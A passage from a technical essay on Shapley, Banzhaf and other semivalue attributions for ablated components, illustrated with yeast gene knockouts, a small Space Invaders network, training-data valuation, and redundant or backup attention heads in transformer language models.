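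Their recipe for an attribution starts with a quantity of interest, then requires a performance function whose value for the full set equals that quantity. This fixes v(N) but not v(∅). For predictions, the model's average prediction is a reasonable default for v(∅), since people often want to know why one case differs from the average. Components have no such default. An experimenter has to justify both terms in the difference v(N) − v(∅), and "the performance of the network" describes only v(N).

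Efficiency also helps compare tasks. Deutscher and colleagues analysed overall growth and 41 narrower tasks, each producing a single constituent of the cell, such as an amino acid or a lipid. The essential genes account for about 95% of the contributions to growth but only a small percentage in some of the narrower tasks. Deutscher and colleagues conclude that single knockouts, which are good at finding essential genes, give a much poorer picture of these tasks. They could express the essential genes' shares as percentages because the contributions to each task sum to a known total. The comparison also depends on producing nothing being a true zero in all 41 tasks. If the fully ablated system scored zero on one task and chance on another, equal percentages would not mean the same thing.

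### Other reference points and their costs

An experimenter can use a minimal working system as the baseline instead of the fully ablated one. This is a core of components that is just enough for some performance. The core always stays intact, so every system in the calculation works at least to some extent, and the remaining components share the improvement over the core. In the compact yeast function, *RAD18* and *REV3* together give a survival of 0.26. With these two as the core, *RAD24* gets 0.42 and *ELG1* gets 0.32, which sum to the remaining 0.74.

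The genes in the core get no number, although survival depends heavily on them. A more serious drawback is that the core is often not unique. *RAD18* and *RAD24* also form a minimal working system, with a survival of 0.17. If they are the core, *ELG1* gets 0.295 out of 0.83, or 36% instead of 43%. The choice of core matters more when either of two components is enough for full performance, because the one the experimenter puts in the core gets no number and the other gets zero. In the metabolic model, the 101 essential genes could not serve as a core on their own, because the model also contains pairs of non-essential genes whose joint loss is lethal. The experimenter would have to decide which gene of each pair to keep.

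A simpler option is to normalize by dividing every value by v(N) − v(∅), so that the values for each task sum to one. But the resulting shares are only as meaningful as the floor, and they become unstable if the intact system barely outperforms the ablated one. Normalization would fail for the network that received noise, because its total would be close to zero. Adamczewski and colleagues note that the total can even be negative if the remaining network misclassifies inputs systematically, and dividing by a negative total reverses the ranking. An experimenter could also divide by the margin over an external benchmark, such as random play. If the floor of the Space Invaders network really is 175, its values sum to 162, which is only 86% of its 189-point margin over random play. The percentages would then no longer account for the whole, which was the reason for wanting efficiency.

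The last option is to ignore systems that perform too badly to be informative. The algorithm in *Neuron Shapley* does this to save time. It ablates filters one at a time in a random order, and when performance falls below a threshold, it stops and records zero for all the remaining filters. This reduces the computation by close to a factor of ten and also keeps most of the arbitrary outputs out of the average. In each order, the recorded contributions sum to v(N) minus the score at which the ablation stopped. That score, which is below the threshold and varies from order to order, therefore replaces v(∅).

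Stopping when the score falls below a threshold works well if further ablations wouldn't restore it, but some networks recover when they lose more components. In the Space Invaders network, disabling neuron 0's self-connection lowers the score, and also disabling a particular input to that neuron restores it. If the first ablation took the score below the threshold, the algorithm would stop there and not record the recovery. The input's large negative value comes from such combinations, so it would shrink towards zero.

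Truncation also violates additivity, because a network can be below the threshold on one task and above it on the sum of two. An experimenter can avoid the dependence on order by assigning the same score to every system below the threshold and calculating ordinary Shapley values from the edited scores. The values then satisfy efficiency relative to the assigned score, but any component that lifts a system over the threshold gets credit for the entire jump, whose size depends partly on that score.

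## The Banzhaf value and other rules without efficiency

An experimenter who only needs a ranking can give up efficiency, and the score of the fully ablated system then matters much less. The best-known rule of this kind is the Banzhaf value. As Wang and Jia (2022) recount in *Data Banzhaf*, Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964 in work on voting power. It is the plain average of a component's marginal contributions:

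βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that lack i.

The Banzhaf value gives every set of other components the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight. The difference is large even in a network of 19 neurons, such as Fakhar and Hilgetag's, where there is one way to ablate all 18 other neurons and 48,620 ways to ablate nine of them. The Shapley value gives the one case as much weight as the 48,620 together, while the Banzhaf value gives it a weight of 1/262,144. If v(∅) rose by 148 points, each neuron's Shapley value would fall by 7.8 and its Banzhaf value by less than 0.001.

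The Banzhaf value still depends on damaged systems. In the same network, 76% of its weight goes to cases where 7 to 11 of the other 18 neurons are intact. If a network with half its neurons produces arbitrary output, the Banzhaf value is no more meaningful than the Shapley value.

In terms of dividends, the formula is

βᵢ(v) = Σ a(T)/2^(|T|−1), summed over all sets T that contain i.

Adding i brings in the dividend of T only if the other members of T are all intact, and that holds for one in 2^(|T|−1) of the sets that lack i. The Shapley value gives i the fraction 1/|T| instead. The fractions agree for single components and pairs, but a member of a triple gets a quarter instead of a third, and a member of a set of ten gets 1/512 instead of 1/10. In the compact yeast function, *RAD18* has a Banzhaf value of 0.3875, *REV3* has 0.2175, *RAD24* has 0.16 and *ELG1* has 0.1225. These sum to 0.8875.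 The three-gene terms are worth 0.45 together, and their members receive only three quarters of it, which accounts for the missing 0.1125. (A limited form of efficiency does survive: if two components are merged into one, its Banzhaf value is the sum of theirs.)

### One curve for each component

Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension, published in 1972, shows how the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the single-knockout effect are related. Let each component i be intact with its own probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The expected performance is then

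f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ a(T) · (the product of xᵢ over all i in T), summed over all sets T.

If every probability is 0 or 1, f is just an entry of the table. The derivative of f with respect to xᵢ is the expected marginal contribution of i. Setting all the probabilities to the same number t gives one curve per component:

mᵢ(t) = Σ a(T) · t^(|T|−1), summed over all sets T that contain i.

The curve shows how much component i matters when each of the others is intact with probability t. For *RAD18* it is 0.55t + 0.45t². The first coefficient comes from the terms that involve one other gene, and the second from those that involve two. At t = 1 all other genes are intact, so the curve gives the single-knockout effect of 1.00. At t = 1/2 all sets of other genes are equally likely, so the curve gives the Banzhaf value of 0.3875.

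The average of the curve over t from 0 to 1 is 0.55/2 + 0.45/3 = 0.425, which is the Shapley value. To see why, let each component return at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the components in a random order. If i returns at time t, each of the others has already returned with probability t, so i adds mᵢ(t) on average. Since i is equally likely to return at any time, its expected contribution is the average of the curve.

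Here t is the probability that a component works fully, and components that work partly need a different treatment.

### The theorem of Dubey, Neyman and Weber

One could average the curve in other ways, for example by giving more weight to high values of t. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979; journal version 1981) proved that such averages are the only rules that satisfy their remaining axioms once efficiency is dropped. They keep symmetry and linearity, which is additivity plus the requirement that doubling v doubles the numbers. They replace the dummy axiom with a weak consequence of it: if every component always adds a fixed amount, each gets the amount it adds. They also require monotonicity, meaning that if restoring a component never lowers performance, no component gets a negative number.

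The rules that satisfy these conditions are the semivalues. There is exactly one for each probability distribution of t on [0,1], and it gives component i the average of mᵢ(t) under that distribution. The uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, which is the only efficient semivalue.

The proof starts with a fixed number of components. Linearity and symmetry imply that the rule is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on how many other components are intact. The condition on constant contributions makes the weights sum to 1. A system that works if and only if more than k components are intact shows that no weight can be negative. A component matters in that system only when exactly k others are intact, so the rule assigns it the total weight of the sets of k other components.

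This still allows rules that correspond to no distribution of t. With three components, for example, a rule could average only the marginal contributions to sets with exactly one other component intact. If an experimenter then adds a fourth component that does nothing, the rule would have to count a set containing only one original component but ignore a set containing only the new one. Both sets have one member, so weights based on size cannot distinguish them.

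Dubey and colleagues therefore require a rule to work for any number of components, and to give the same values whether or not the experimenter lists irrelevant components. They treat the weight of S as the probability that exactly the components in S are intact. Symmetry makes the components interchangeable. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an infinite sequence of interchangeable yes-or-no events behaves like flips of a coin whose bias, t, was drawn at random beforehand.

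Two families of semivalues are common in machine learning. A weighted Banzhaf value puts all the weight on a single t. The Beta Shapley values, which Kwon and Zou (2021) introduced in *Beta Shapley*, have two parameters, α and β, and weight t in proportion to t^(β−1)(1−t)^(α−1). Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, Beta(16,1) concentrates on small sets of intact components, and Beta(1,16) concentrates on large ones. The table shows several semivalues for the compact yeast function.

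| Rule | Distribution of t | *RAD18* | *REV3* | *RAD24* | *ELG1* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-knockout effect | always 1 | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.470 | 0.370 | 2.450 |
| Beta(1,16) | mostly near 1 | 0.918 | 0.556 | 0.427 | 0.335 | 2.235 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value | always 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.518 | 0.396 | 0.311 | 2.084 |
| Shapley value | uniform | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.143 | 1.000 |
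| Banzhaf value | always 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.218 | 0.160 | 0.123 | 0.888 |
| Beta(16,1) | mostly near 0 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.074 |

The theorem weakens some of the usual arguments for the Shapley value. For instance, an appendix to *Neuron Shapley* proves that its values satisfy symmetry, additivity and the zero case of the dummy axiom. Every semivalue satisfies these properties, including the single-knockout effect.

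### Which states of damage matter

All six rules in the table rank the four genes in the same order because the genes' curves do not cross between 0 and 1. In other systems the curves can cross, and the ranking can then depend on the rule. Suppose either of two redundant components is enough for full performance. Each matters only when the other is ablated, so its curve is 1 − t. A third component that always contributes 0.3 ranks below them when t is below 0.7 and above them when t is higher. The redundant components therefore rank first under the Shapley and Banzhaf values, which give them 0.5 each, but last under single knockouts, which give them zero.

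The choice between these rankings depends on facts about the system as well as on mathematics. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes the weights as an assumption about which sets are more likely or more relevant to consider. For components, this is an assumption about which states of damage matter. If faults occur one at a time and someone repairs each one before the next, t = 1 is the right choice. If each component is out of order a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, t = 0.9 gives the expected loss from ablating a given component.

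It is harder to find a real system for which t = 1/2 is realistic. In the yeast model of Deutscher and colleagues, growth requires all 101 essential genes, so an essential gene matters only if the other 100 are intact. With t = 1/2 the probability of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an experimenter who ablated genes by coin flips would in practice never see the yeast grow. With t = 0.99 the probability is 37%. The Shapley value avoids the problem by including values of t close to 1.

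The uniform distribution suits someone who has no idea how severe the damage will be and treats all levels as equally likely, though that is also an assumption. A better reason to choose it is a need for shares that add up to the total. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide an attention head's importance among its three kinds of input (queries, keys and values), then uses the shares as weights when tracing which earlier components influence the head. The shares have to sum to the head's importance relative to its score with all three inputs corrupted, and Banzhaf values generally would not.

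Semivalues give all sets of the same size the same weight, so none of them fits damage that affects some components more than others. A stroke, for instance, tends to damage neighbouring brain regions together. Probabilistic values, which Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) study in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, drop symmetry as well as efficiency. A set's weight can then depend on which components it contains, so a researcher could base the weights on how often each pattern of damage occurs in patients.

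### The best additive approximation

A second argument for the Banzhaf value comes from least-squares prediction. Suppose we predict every entry of the table by a constant plus one number for each intact component, and choose these values to minimize the sum of squared errors. Each component is intact in half of the 2ⁿ entries, and its state is uncorrelated with the states of the others, so the best number for it is the average performance with the component intact minus the average with it ablated. This difference is the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia credit the result to a 1992 paper by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman.

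For the compact yeast function, the approximation explains 71% of the variance over all combinations but fits poorly at the extremes. It predicts a survival of −0.25 (the best constant) for the fully ablated strain and 0.64 for the intact one, when the true values are 0 and 1. Requiring efficiency would make the difference between these two predictions equal to the true difference of 1, but would worsen the fit elsewhere.

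The Banzhaf value satisfies three of the four axioms and also minimizes squared error, although Kaufman and colleagues treated axioms and error minimization as alternatives.

The connection with fitting extends to the other semivalues. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier theorem that every semivalue solves a weighted least-squares problem, up to a constant added to all components. The fit leaves out the fully ablated system and the intact system. For the Shapley value of five components, it weights each set of one or four intact components three times as heavily as each set of two or three. Since adding a constant doesn't change the order of the components, Li and colleagues consider efficiency a normalization step that is often redundant for rankings.

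Estimating the Banzhaf value also takes relatively few measurements. An experimenter can flip a fair coin for each component to decide whether to ablate it, measure the resulting system, and repeat. Every measurement then contributes to the estimate for every component, as part of either its intact average or its ablated average. Wang and Jia show that the number of measurements needed to estimate all the values to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of n. The same method works for any weighted Banzhaf value if the coin is weighted to keep each component intact with probability t.

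### Rescaling the Banzhaf values

Multiplying every Banzhaf value by the factor that makes them sum to the total restores efficiency. For the yeast genes, this means dividing by 0.8875, which raises *RAD18* from 0.3875 to 0.437. Rescaling preserves the order of the values within one table if the factor is positive.

But the rescaled values are no longer additive. The yeast function is the sum of its two-gene terms, worth 0.55, and its three-gene terms, worth 0.45. The Banzhaf values of the two-gene terms already sum to 0.55, so they need no rescaling, and *RAD18* gets 0.275. Those of the three-gene terms sum to 0.3375, so they are multiplied by 4/3, and *RAD18* gets 0.15. These add up to 0.425, while rescaling the values of the whole function gave 0.437. *RAD18*'s value therefore depends on whether the experimenter rescales before or after adding the parts.

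The parts sum to the Shapley value here because all terms within each part have the same number of genes. No other rescaling would avoid the conflict. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues are identical if their numbers always have the same sum, so the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

Rescaling breaks the dummy axiom as well. Suppose a sixth gene added 0.1 to survival whichever other genes were intact. The total would be 1.1 and the Banzhaf values would sum to 0.9875, so rescaling would give the sixth gene 0.111 instead of the 0.1 it adds.

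### Evidence from training data

The best evidence that dropping efficiency can help comes from data valuation, where the players are training examples and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Neural networks trained twice on the same data differ in accuracy because the usual training algorithm involves chance. To test how stable the resulting rankings of examples are, Wang and Jia repeated the valuation five times with different random seeds, using images from the CIFAR10 dataset. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for the leave-one-out effect (the single-knockout effect of an example), 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

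They explain this result with a theorem about the smallest change to the table that can reverse the order of two players. Among all semivalues, this change is largest for the Banzhaf value. With 19 players it is about 29 times as large as for the Shapley value, but with five players it is only 1.15 times as large.

The theorem assumes that the two players differ by some minimum amount at every size of set, including the empty one. The yeast genes don't meet this condition, since no gene restores any survival on its own. If all 32 combinations had been measured directly, with independent errors of the same size, the gap between *REV3* and *RAD24*, relative to its error, would be only 8% larger for the Banzhaf value than for the Shapley value, and 16% larger than for single knockouts. An experimenter who instead used most of the 32 measurements to measure each of the five single knockouts six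 times would separate these two genes better than with either the Banzhaf or the Shapley value.

More stable rankings were not always better at finding bad data. Wang and Jia flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples in 13 datasets and tested how well low values identified them. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only when a rule finds most of the mislabelled examples and flags few correct ones. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight datasets, tied on one and did worse on four. They describe its overall performance as the best, but its mean F1 score over the 13 datasets is 0.329, against 0.348 for the Shapley value, because it did much worse on some datasets. Its advantage was more consistent when they used the values to decide how often to train on each example. It then gave higher accuracy on 12 of the 13 datasets, by at most 2.4 percentage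 points, and tied on the other.

Kwon and Zou had earlier tested the Beta Shapley values on 15 datasets, using logistic regression and 50 repetitions. With 10% of labels flipped, the mean F1 score was 0.458 for Beta(16,1), 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. They attribute the gain to the fact that a single example has less effect as the training set grows. In their tests with 200 examples, mislabelled and correct examples became indistinguishable once the training set exceeded about 150. But when Wang and Jia repeated the comparison with neural networks, Beta(16,1) did better than the Shapley value on only two of nine datasets. The best distribution of t apparently depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. In Kwon and Zou's tests, the Shapley value was slightly better than the alternatives for removing harmful examples from the full dataset, the task closest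 to ablation among those they tested.

Later work has looked at other kinds of players. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that Banzhaf and Shapley values often rank the input features of decision trees similarly. Liu and colleagues mention model components as possible players. But there seems to be no comparable test of semivalues on neurons, genes or attention heads.

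The results for training examples may not carry over to components. Training randomness does not affect a network that is ablated after training and always tested on the same inputs, though colony counts and game scores do vary between measurements. A component can also matter most when the others are present, as *RAD18* does when all the other genes are intact, whereas a training example usually matters most when there are few others. For the five yeast genes, Beta(16,1) would put 80% of its weight on what a gene adds to a strain that lacks the other four. In the compact function, that contribution is zero for every gene.

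## Redundant and backup components under the dummy and symmetry axioms

Every dividend in the compact yeast function is positive, so none of its genes can replace another. Components with substitutes are a harder test of the axioms, and language models contain many such components.

### Spare parts and essential parts

Two systems each have n components and a performance of 1 when intact and 0 when fully ablated. In the first system, any one component is enough for full performance, so each is a spare. In the second, performance is 0 unless all n components are intact, so each is essential.

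The Shapley value gives every component 1/n in both systems, because efficiency fixes the sum and symmetry makes the shares equal. A spare changes the outcome only when all the other components are ablated, and an essential component does so only when all the others are intact. Each condition holds for one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of other components, so the Banzhaf value of every component is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ in both systems. The table shows both systems with three components, along with a third system in which any two are enough.

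| Rule | Any one is enough | Any two are enough | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-knockout effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, t = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Effect of restoring only this component | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement between the first and last columns is an instance of a general result about dual games. The dual of a performance function v, as Pintér defines it, is

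v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S),

which is the performance the intact system loses when the components in S are ablated. If any one component is enough, the system loses its performance only when all are ablated, so the dual is the system in which all are needed. The reverse also holds. *The topology of simple games* notes that for pass-or-fail games the dual of the dual is the original game.

To see why the values agree, write out a marginal contribution in the dual:

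v*(S ∪ {i}) − v*(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i})).

The right-hand side is what i adds, in the original system, to the set of all other components outside S. So the dual has the same marginal contributions as the original, but each belongs to the complementary set. If S contains s of the n − 1 other components, its complement contains n − 1 − s. The Shapley value gives sets of these two sizes equal weight, and the Banzhaf value gives all sets equal weight, so both values are the same for the dual as for the original. Duality replaces t by 1 − t in the curve mᵢ(t), so any semivalue whose distribution of t is symmetric around ½ also gives the same numbers for a system and its dual.

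The result also covers systems whose components are not interchangeable. *Game theoretic foundations of the Gately power measure for directed networks* (2023) compares two ways of scoring a set of nodes in a network. One counts the nodes that receive a link from at least one member of the set, and the other counts the nodes whose incoming links all come from the set. These scores define dual games, so each node has the same Shapley value in both.

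The dual of the compact yeast function describes an imaginary yeast in which *RAD18* alone gives full survival, *REV3* alone gives 0.61, and no single knockout does any harm. The dual has the same Shapley values as the original function, so these values alone do not show whether losing *RAD18* would kill the cell or have no effect.

A rule that favours one end of the curve separates the two cases, but its scores also depend on how much the function is worth. With t = 0.9, a score of 0.01 could belong to one of three spares for a function worth 1, or to one of three essential parts of a function worth 0.012. Single knockouts give a spare the same score as a component that does nothing. An experimenter therefore needs at least two scores to tell these cases apart.

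Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use two kinds of experiment for this reason. They describe the connections inside a language model as logic gates. The component at an OR gate works if any of its inputs is intact, and the component at an AND gate needs them all. They prove that ablating parts of a working model identifies complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, while restoring parts of a corrupted model identifies complete OR gates but not complete AND gates. Using both, they found that OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function, whereas AND gates often joined paths that each performed a different necessary function.

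Combining ablation and restoration can still miss components if the experimenter changes only one at a time. If a system needs any two of its three components to work, ablating one from the intact system doesn't change the outcome, and neither does restoring one to the fully ablated system. Interaction indices, which measure joint effects directly, are better suited to such cases.

### Copies of a component

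Suppose a component produces a performance of 1 on its own, and someone adds an exact copy as a backup. The original's Shapley value falls from 1 to ½, although it works exactly as before. With k identical components, each gets 1/k. The Banzhaf value halves with every added copy, because the original now improves performance only in sets without the new copy.

Adding a copy of one component can also change the values of others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this for input features, and the same arithmetic applies to components. If A and B are both needed for a performance of 1, each gets ½. If C, a copy of B, is then added, A's value rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. Together, B and C get ⅓, less than the ½ B had alone, because A is now the only component without a replacement.

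These changes are right if the values are meant to divide up the system's performance. Two copies of a detector that improves accuracy by 20 points cannot each be credited with 20 points, since the system improves by only 20. The changes are also right if the values are meant to reflect how much a component matters under random damage, because the original matters less once it has a backup, and A matters more than B.

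Shapley values are wrong if the question is what a component is capable of. Suppose a researcher finds the same detector, with the same weights, in two networks, one of which also contains a duplicate of it. Judged by its Shapley value, the detector would seem twice as good in the network without the duplicate. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) similarly argues that, when the aim is to learn about the data, duplicating an input feature should not change the importance of that feature or any other.

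No rule that is both efficient and symmetric can meet this requirement. If the original component had a value of 1 before the copy was added, efficiency keeps the total at 1 and symmetry splits it equally, so each gets 1/2. A measure of capacity must therefore violate one of the two axioms.

Weighted Shapley values, which Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet axiomatized in 1987, give up symmetry by dividing each dividend in proportion to the components' weights, as in the earlier example where *RAD18* counted double. When one component is a copy of another, the one with the greater weight gets less credit, because a greater weight increases a component's share of an overlap as well as its share of a synergy. The original and its copy each have a dividend of 1 alone, and their joint dividend is −1. If the original has three times the copy's weight, it takes three quarters of the −1 and ends up with ¼,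 while the copy gets ¾.

To leave the original's value at 1, the copy has to take the whole negative dividend, which amounts to always restoring the copy last. The same convention restores the values of ½ for A and B and gives C zero. But the experimenter must know which component is the copy. This may be possible for a duplicated gene with a known history, but two similar neurons in a trained network have no obvious order of precedence. (Kumar and colleagues discuss a related proposal that takes the order from causal knowledge.)

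The other option is to give up efficiency. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020), Catav and colleagues score a feature by its largest marginal contribution to any set of other features. As *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) explains, three properties single out this rule:

- A feature's importance is at least what it adds to all the other features.
- Removing features from the analysis never increases the importance of those that remain.
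- The scores are the smallest that satisfy the first two conditions.

Catav and colleagues prove that adding a copy of a feature leaves all existing scores unchanged. If another feature contributes most to a set that includes the copy, replacing the copy with the original gives the same contribution. The original itself contributes most to a set that lacks the copy, and that set was available before the copy was added.

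Applied to components, the rule gives an original and each of its copies a score of 1. In the compact yeast function, the scores match the single-knockout effects because each gene adds most when all the others are intact. But the rule does not distinguish spares from essential parts either. Each component has the same marginal contributions in a system and in its dual, so its maximum is the same in both.

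Using the maximum is also risky with ablation data. A neuron that harms performance in most combinations gets a positive score if it helps in one. With five genes, the score is the largest of 16 differences, so errors tend to inflate it, and a single badly predicted entry could determine it.

### Backups that are idle until something fails

Some substitutes do nothing while the system is intact. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, gives a toy model in which one component passes on a signal u and a second outputs zero as long as the first works. If an experimenter ablates the first, the second outputs u instead, so the final output doesn't change.

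The backup is not a dummy, because it restores the whole output whenever the first component is missing. The table of performances is the same as for two components that both work all the time and overlap completely. Each component therefore gets ½, although in the intact system the first does all the work and the backup does nothing. The axioms cannot prevent this because v records how well each damaged system performs, not which component does the work.

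Whether the backup deserves the ½ again depends on the question. A rule that averages over states of damage should give the backup some credit, because it is useful when other components fail. But the ½ is misleading if the aim is to explain how the intact system produces its output.

The Shapley value does have one advantage over measurements of the intact system. It can distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component because it also includes systems in which the primary component is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two can have the same activity, derivative and single-ablation effect, so no score based on these three quantities alone can tell them apart.

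Gong and colleagues studied a well-known example of backup components in GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help produce the right name. Ablating all three reduces the margin between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups were already partly active before the ablation, so the toy model is an idealization even here.

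To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of ablating each head increases once the primary heads are removed. Ranking heads by this increase places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads are ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model. The method needs far fewer measurements than the Shapley value, but the experimenter must already know which heads are primary.

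### A score of zero without a dummy

A component that is not a dummy can still have a score of zero. Suppose component 1 has a dividend of 1 on its own, and the pair {1,2} has a dividend of −2. The resulting table is

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0, v({1,2}) = −1.

Component 1 adds 1 to performance when component 2 is ablated and subtracts 1 when component 2 is intact. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both weight these two effects equally, so both are 0, even though ablating component 1 always changes performance by one point.

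A component that is not a dummy cannot have a Shapley value of zero if restoring a component never lowers performance. All marginal contributions are then zero or positive, so their average is zero only if each of them is. Real systems do not always meet this condition, as the self-connection of neuron 0 showed. An experimenter who samples orders of return already has the individual marginal contributions, and can report their spread along with the average without further measurements. For component 1, the contributions are +1 and −1, which shows that it is not a dummy.

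A component can also be a dummy for one performance function but not for another. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) zeroed 729 attention heads of GPT-2-XL that seemed redundant on a standard text-prediction benchmark. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved by 0.92. But the model also reproduced 91.5% fewer training passages word for word, so clearly many of these heads contributed to verbatim recall.

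### How common redundancy is in transformers

Researchers have known since 2019 that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can lose many attention heads with little harm. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed very little. According to *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026), earlier work often found that one head per layer was enough. However, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that while removing individual heads often did no harm, removing one particular head in the first layer reduced performance to almost nothing.

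A harmless ablation is weak evidence of redundancy, because the component might be irrelevant. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ablated the six most influential heads of a classifier that detects malicious prompts. Its F1 score fell by at most 0.015 from about 0.91. They suggest redundancy as an explanation but leave testing it to future work.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, interpreting ablation results from a model of gene activity as distributed redundancy. Ablating the 50 of the model's 324 attention heads that best recovered known gene regulation had no significant effect on how well it predicted the results of gene knockdowns, but ablating 20 random heads did. However, the baseline score of 0.704 is also the score of the attention patterns in one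 late layer. If the experiment measured those patterns, components after that layer could not have affected the result and would be dummies for this measure, even if they matter to the model.

Joint ablation gives better evidence. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers with 20 components to sort numbers, then ablated the components that had large gradients but little individual effect. Ablating them one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss. The ratio to the sum of the single losses would be smaller. Results varied greatly between the ten trained networks. In one, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to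 zero. In another, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports lesions that closely resemble the system in which any one component is enough. The study looked for sets of heads whose joint ablation raised the probability of a target class above 0.5. In 37 of the 54 lesions, sparing any one head undid the effect. This is partly expected, because the search stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.5 and then removed unnecessary heads. The result shows that such sets exist, but not how often a model relies on them.

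Self-repair does not always come from backup components. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same name-completion task and ablated the ten heads in GPT-2-XL that contributed most to the right answer. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Other components contributed 0.51 more than before, and heads that normally suppress the answer subtracted 0.32 less. Most of the remainder came from the rescaling of the final output. The suppressing heads subtracted less because there was less to suppress once the ablated heads were gone, not because they had taken over any work.

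Something similar may happen between whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even when nothing is ablated. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's output is stronger. Ablating a layer therefore presumably also removes the next layer's correction, which makes the ablated layer's net effect smaller than its output would suggest.

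Gupta and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data. They ablated enough heads to remove a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole amount, but the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. In a second experiment, they removed about 0.8 logits and prevented the backup and suppressing heads from adjusting. The smallest model then lost 0.73 logits, compared with a slight gain when those heads could adjust, and the largest lost 1.02 instead of 0.58. So the larger model still repairs itself, but less completely. On this task, at least, measuring only the effect of ablation would make the heads appear much more important in the larger model, even though their direct contribution was about the same.

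## Synergy, opposition and interaction indices

A component's average contribution does not show which other components it depends on. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, ablating neuron 0's self-connection did more damage than ablating the whole neuron. The network is small enough to trace one dependence between components in detail.

### The self-connection and its opponent

Twelve of the network's 19 neurons are inputs, which are numbered negatively and receive compressed features of two game frames. Six are outputs, one for each action. The single ablations, with 512 samples each, gave different results from the Shapley values for several elements.

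| Element | Ablated alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Almost no effect | Highest of the neurons |
| Neurons −1 and −9 | Largest losses of the neurons | Lower than neuron 0 |
| Neurons 4 and −5 | Score improved | No comparable harm |
| Neuron −4 | No notable effect | Negative |
| Connection 0 → 0 | Largest loss of all | Highest of the connections |
| Connection −1 → 4 | Clear loss | Second highest of the connections |
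| Connection −4 → 0 | Almost no effect | Strongly negative |

Recordings of the neurons' activity explained the difference. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and the self-connection inhibits it. Input −1 drives neuron 4, which stands for an action that the intact network often selects. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes more active than neuron 4, and the player stands still. If the connection from −4 is also missing, neuron 0 never becomes active enough to do this, and the network plays normally.

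A simplified model with two components reproduces this pattern. Let performance be 1 if the network plays and 0 if it freezes, which happens only when the input from −4 is intact and the self-connection is ablated. The single-knockout effects are 1 for the self-connection and 0 for the input, and the Shapley values are ½ and −½. The input's negative Shapley value therefore reveals harm that single ablations miss, but neither number shows that the input is harmful only when the self-connection is ablated.

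The model does not explain why neuron 0 itself has the highest value of any neuron. Ablating it removes both connections at once, which should do no harm. Its value must come from networks that also lack other neurons, and Fakhar and Hilgetag do not trace what happens in those networks.

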